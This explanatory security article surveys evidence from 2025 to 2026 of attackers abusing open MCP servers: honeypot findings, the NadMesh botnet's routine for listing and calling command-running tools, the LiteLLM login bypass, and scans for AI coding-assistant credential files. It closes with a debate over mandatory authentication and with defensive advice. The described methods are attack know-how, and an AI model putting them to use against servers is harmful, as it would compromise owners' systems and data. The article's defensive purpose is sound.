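Knostic warned in July 2025 that strangers could use open MCP servers to steal data, run up cloud bills and take over machines, but it reported no cases of this happening. Over the next year, security companies set up honeypots and analyzed malware to learn whether attackers had started. In November 2025 they saw little except scanning. By July 2026, attackers were running commands on an open honeypot, and a botnet had a routine for calling tools on any open server it found.

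### Scanning, but few attacks

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, set up MCP honeypots in three configurations and reported the results in early November 2025. One accepted anyone, one required an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), and one imitated a developer's machine with a key left visible as bait. Scanners found every honeypot within days, but activity then leveled off, and GreyNoise recorded no attack written for MCP. The honeypots received the same generic probes that reach any address on the internet. However, GreyNoise's wider monitoring showed a growing number of scanners looking for MCP servers.

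*What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a commentary on the security blog mbgsec, calls it strange that no security vendors had contacted the honeypots, since several had published scans by then. Their scanning methods may explain this. Knostic, for example, contacted only addresses that Shodan had already recorded with signs of MCP, so it would not have contacted a new honeypot at first. Low traffic to a few honeypots is therefore weak evidence about activity on servers that had been online for months.

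Attacks on MCP software appeared two months later. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026) summarizes GreyNoise's records for January 3 to 9, which show three campaigns exploiting flaws that included command injection in MCP servers. Command injection is a programming error that lets a caller insert a system command into an ordinary input, such as a file name, so these attackers needed servers that were both exposed and flawed.

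By the end of January, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of attack traffic on honeypots run by the AI security company Pillar Security, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Techzine attributes the searches to a different group from the one that was selling stolen access to AI models. The percentage measures searches for targets rather than attacks on them, and it depends on how much other traffic the honeypots received.

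### An open decoy under attack

The clearest record of people abusing an open server comes from a decoy, an MCP server without authentication that ran from May to July 2026. The numbers are hard to check because the available account, OffSeq's threat-feed entry *AI-Native security platform*, does not name the researchers. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them sent MCP messages, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched a store of secrets 248 times. Four tried to break out of the container, the isolated environment meant to confine them.

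Tool calls grew from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Attackers later used three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the account holder's expense. Knostic had warned of both harms a year earlier. The attackers apparently did all this with ordinary tool calls.

Only about 4% of the sources that used MCP went on to attack. Some of the others may have been researchers, whose handshakes look the same as an attacker's. This similarity also makes it harder to interpret the findings of *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026), published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet. Santander Pelaez examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a few low-traffic sites and no MCP server. The host received valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses, more than sent any other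 kind of probe in the logs.

These scanners sent a correctly formed "initialize" request and waited for an MCP server to reply, whereas most scanners only request a web page to check whether it exists. Other requests in the same logs looked for the settings files of AI coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor, which can contain passwords and keys. Santander Pelaez concluded that the scan was broad and not the work of one researcher. The search for credential files suggests that at least some of the traffic had a criminal motive. But the logs do not show who controlled the 49 addresses, and one operator can rent many addresses.

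### A botnet that calls MCP tools

In early July 2026, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin observed a new botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. They named it NadMesh, after the phrase "n4d mesh controller" in its source code (QiAnXin XLab, *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, 2026). The hijacked machines scan for new victims, many in cloud providers' address ranges, and try more than 20 methods of attack.

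XLab lists the methods in order of priority, and the first is a call to an MCP tool that runs commands. The botnet's control program also records which MCP tools on a hijacked machine could be exploited, and it has a category for successful attacks through an MCP server's database tool. MCP was therefore a deliberate target, though not the main one in every part of the operation. A separate program uses Shodan to find AI services and moves them to the front of the queue, but it searches for products that run AI models, such as Ollama and ComfyUI, and not for MCP servers.

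Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), published on August 20, tested the malware against a fake MCP server in a sealed laboratory network. The name in the code and the control server match those in XLab's report, so both reports describe the same campaign. The fake server offered one tool for running commands but never ran anything. The malware opened a session, requested the tool list, picked out the command tool, called it with a harmless test command and reported the reply to its controller.

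This is the strongest evidence that merely leaving a server open is dangerous. Datadog Security Labs points out that an attacker needs no software flaw if the server already lets anyone run commands. MCP's common format also makes the attacker's work easier, because one program can list and call the tools of every server, whoever built it.

The malware made 1,534 tool calls in 30 seconds, but Datadog warns that this figure does not reflect real attack rates, since the fake server answered every request. The test also could not measure how many real MCP servers the botnet had taken over. In July, XLab described NadMesh as still at an early stage. Honeypots may miss some of its activity because its operators automatically blacklist addresses that look like decoys.

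### Break-ins through a gateway

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from late August 2026, also reports real exploitation, based on honeypots that imitated a range of AI software. The MCP-related attacks, however, came through flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards an organization's requests to AI models and can connect those models to MCP servers.

One flaw was in the gateway's login check. When a token failed the check, the software treated the caller as an unrestricted user, so any token worked, even a single letter. The other flaw was in a feature for testing the settings of a new MCP server. The gateway started whatever program the settings named, and attackers used this to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Their program then returned a valid MCP handshake, so the test appeared to succeed.

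Neither case is an example of the exposure that Knostic found. A LiteLLM gateway that required a login could still have been open to the first attack. Wiz advises treating any AI service that is "unauthenticated on the internet" as already compromised. The rule is sensible for deciding how urgently to act, but these honeypots do not establish it for MCP servers. The open decoy and the NadMesh malware support it better.

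### Who should require a login?

Weeks before Knostic's scan, the security consultancy IOActive argued in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (June 3, 2025) that MCP should make authentication mandatory. Its staff had started a published MCP server on their own network and found that they could query a database through it without logging in. Changing one network setting would have opened the database to outsiders. They then searched Shodan for typical MCP headers, much as Knostic did later, and found two public servers. Shodan had already labeled one of them "compromised", though IOActive did not establish how that had happened.

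IOActive argued that as long as authentication is optional, a company can follow the specification in full and still leave its server open. If authentication were mandatory, companies could no longer defend an open server as compliant.

Merritt Baer, chief security officer of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, also blamed the protocol. In October 2025, Baer told VentureBeat that MCP was repeating "the same mistake we've seen in every major protocol rollout: insecure defaults." Baer predicted a decade of cleaning up breaches unless developers built in authentication from the start and limited each program, also from the start, to the access it needs.

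In the announcement republished by CIO Influence, Knostic's chief executive, Gadi Evron, warned companies adopting AI that they risked exposing sensitive data and functions to unauthorized users, and that "security issues will find you if you do not seek them out."

Cruz, at Bitsight, took the opposite view from IOActive. Cruz argued that although Anthropic wrote the specification, it is not the company's job to enforce how every server handles authorization: "The specification offers guidance, not guarantees." Cruz said that decision falls to each server's owner, but did not think owners were handling it well. Many were rushing to get something working, and some relied on coding assistants that might put a server online without their noticing.

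Knostic and Enkrypt AI sell security products for AI systems, Bitsight sells assessments of companies' exposure, and IOActive sells security testing, so all four have a commercial interest in the subject. The US National Security Agency does not. Its guidance of May 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, criticizes the protocol for leaving it to developers whether to connect a session to an identity. It also criticizes the developers, noting that "many implementations omit authentication entirely." It gives the example of a simple weather server that someone reasonably puts online without a login or other restrictions, then later adapts to handle sensitive data without revisiting that decision.

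In April 2026 the security company Ox Security reported that the design of the official software kits for building MCP servers and clients could let attackers run commands on vulnerable systems, and called this an architectural decision by Anthropic. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic dismissed the report as describing "expected behavior", which left individual projects to write their own fixes. This dispute is about running commands rather than logging in, but responsibility is divided in the way Cruz described.

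IOActive and Cruz disagree less than they first appear to. No standard can force owners to configure their servers properly, so they remain responsible whatever it requires. But a stricter standard could change what developers do by default and what customers can demand. Wording the rule is the harder problem, because it would have to exempt stdio servers and servers for public documentation, perhaps by requiring a login unless the owner deliberately switches it off.

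### Authorization is still optional

The maintainers have released two versions of MCP since Knostic's scan, and neither requires authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page, from the November 25, 2025 version, and its *Authorization* (2026) page, from the July 28, 2026 version, both still open with "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." The recommendation for HTTP servers is also unchanged. In September, WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described the July version as current.

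The July version makes logins safer on servers that have them. When a client worked with many servers, each with its own login service, a malicious login service could trick it into sending over a code that an honest service had issued. The client must now record which service it is using and, when a reply names its sender, check that the two match. Credentials from one login service are also no longer valid with another.

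The most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' OAuth tests let an unknown client register any address to receive a login code. The maintainers now also discourage that kind of registration and plan to remove it. In the method they prefer, the client identifies itself with a web address, and the login service fetches a document from there that lists where it may send codes. This prevents an attacker from simply adding a return address to someone else's application, but the attacker can still publish a document on their own website, so a user who approves an unfamiliar application remains at risk.

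Such rules do not help a server that never requires a token, and developers do not always follow them. WorkOS lists two checks as "still widely omitted". One of them, compulsory since June 2025, requires the client to name the server for which it is requesting a token. Some developers would probably resist IOActive's mandatory login too.

### Finding servers without a handshake

The July 2026 version also removed the handshake on which Knostic's scan depended, for reasons of scale rather than security. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the handshake created a session that tied a client to one copy of a server, which made it awkward to spread traffic over many machines. Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it.

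Knostic's program would not recognize a server that supports only the new version. A scanner can instead send "server/discover", a new request for a server's features, or go straight to "tools/list". Sending "tools/list" is more informative because it tests in one step what Knostic tested by hand on 119 servers.

Open servers are no safer as a result. Under the old versions, a stranger had to complete the handshake before calling a tool. In the release announcement's example (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a single request calls a search tool without any earlier request. A stranger who can guess a tool's name can call it without first requesting the list of tools.

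Old servers will stay online for some time. The requests in Santander Pelaez's logs used the March 2025 version of the protocol, and the NadMesh malware used the first version, presumably because enough servers still accept them. A full count now requires both old and new kinds of request. If a scan that uses only the old handshake finds fewer servers in 2027, the owners may have upgraded their software without adding a login.

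The largest gap in Knostic's method is that it left out servers that refused its first request. The rules for protected servers offer a way to fill this gap. A protected server's 401 reply can link to a document that gives the location of its login service, and a scanner could follow that link and count the server as protected. Other services that use OAuth can publish the same kind of document, so the scanner would need other evidence that the server uses MCP.

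### Protecting a server

Defenders who disagree about the specification give much the same practical advice. The most effective measure is to keep the server off the public internet. Cruz recommends stdio where possible and an internal network otherwise, VentureBeat recommends accepting connections only from the same machine unless remote access is necessary, and the NSA recommends running servers locally when possible. This stops scanners and botnets from reaching the server, so it also protects against undiscovered flaws. It does not stop a dishonest employee, or an attacker who has already broken into another machine on the same network.

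If outsiders do need access, the server should require a login. Cruz, Wiz and Santander Pelaez all recommend this for servers with anything to protect. Cruz prefers OAuth but accepts other secure methods. A login that covers every request would have defeated the simple routine in the NadMesh malware. However, a faulty login check can let everyone in, as the LiteLLM case shows.

Server owners should install security updates quickly and avoid abandoned software. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so there may be nobody to fix a newly discovered flaw.

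Other measures limit the damage once an attacker is inside. Wiz advises giving AI services only the cloud permissions they need and blocking their outgoing connections where possible. A read-only database tool cannot delete records, even if an attacker calls it. Blocking outgoing connections would interrupt an attack like NadMesh's by preventing the hijacked server from downloading the rest of the malware. Santander Pelaez adds that tools for fetching web pages should refuse the internal addresses where cloud providers keep temporary credentials. Padilla's test suggested that one live server lacked this protection.

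The July 2026 version gives owners another way to restrict tools. It requires every HTTP request to name its method and tool in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can block a dangerous tool without reading the whole message. The server must reject any request whose header doesn't match its contents, so a caller cannot get a deletion through by labeling it a search.

Logs help owners notice what these measures miss. Santander Pelaez suggests searching them for requests to "/mcp" and "/sse". On a machine without an MCP server, any such request is a sign of scanning. On a machine that has one, Datadog's researchers recommend watching for calls to tools that run commands, write files or query databases. They also recommend watching for an MCP server that starts a shell or a download program, which a weather server, for example, would not need to do.
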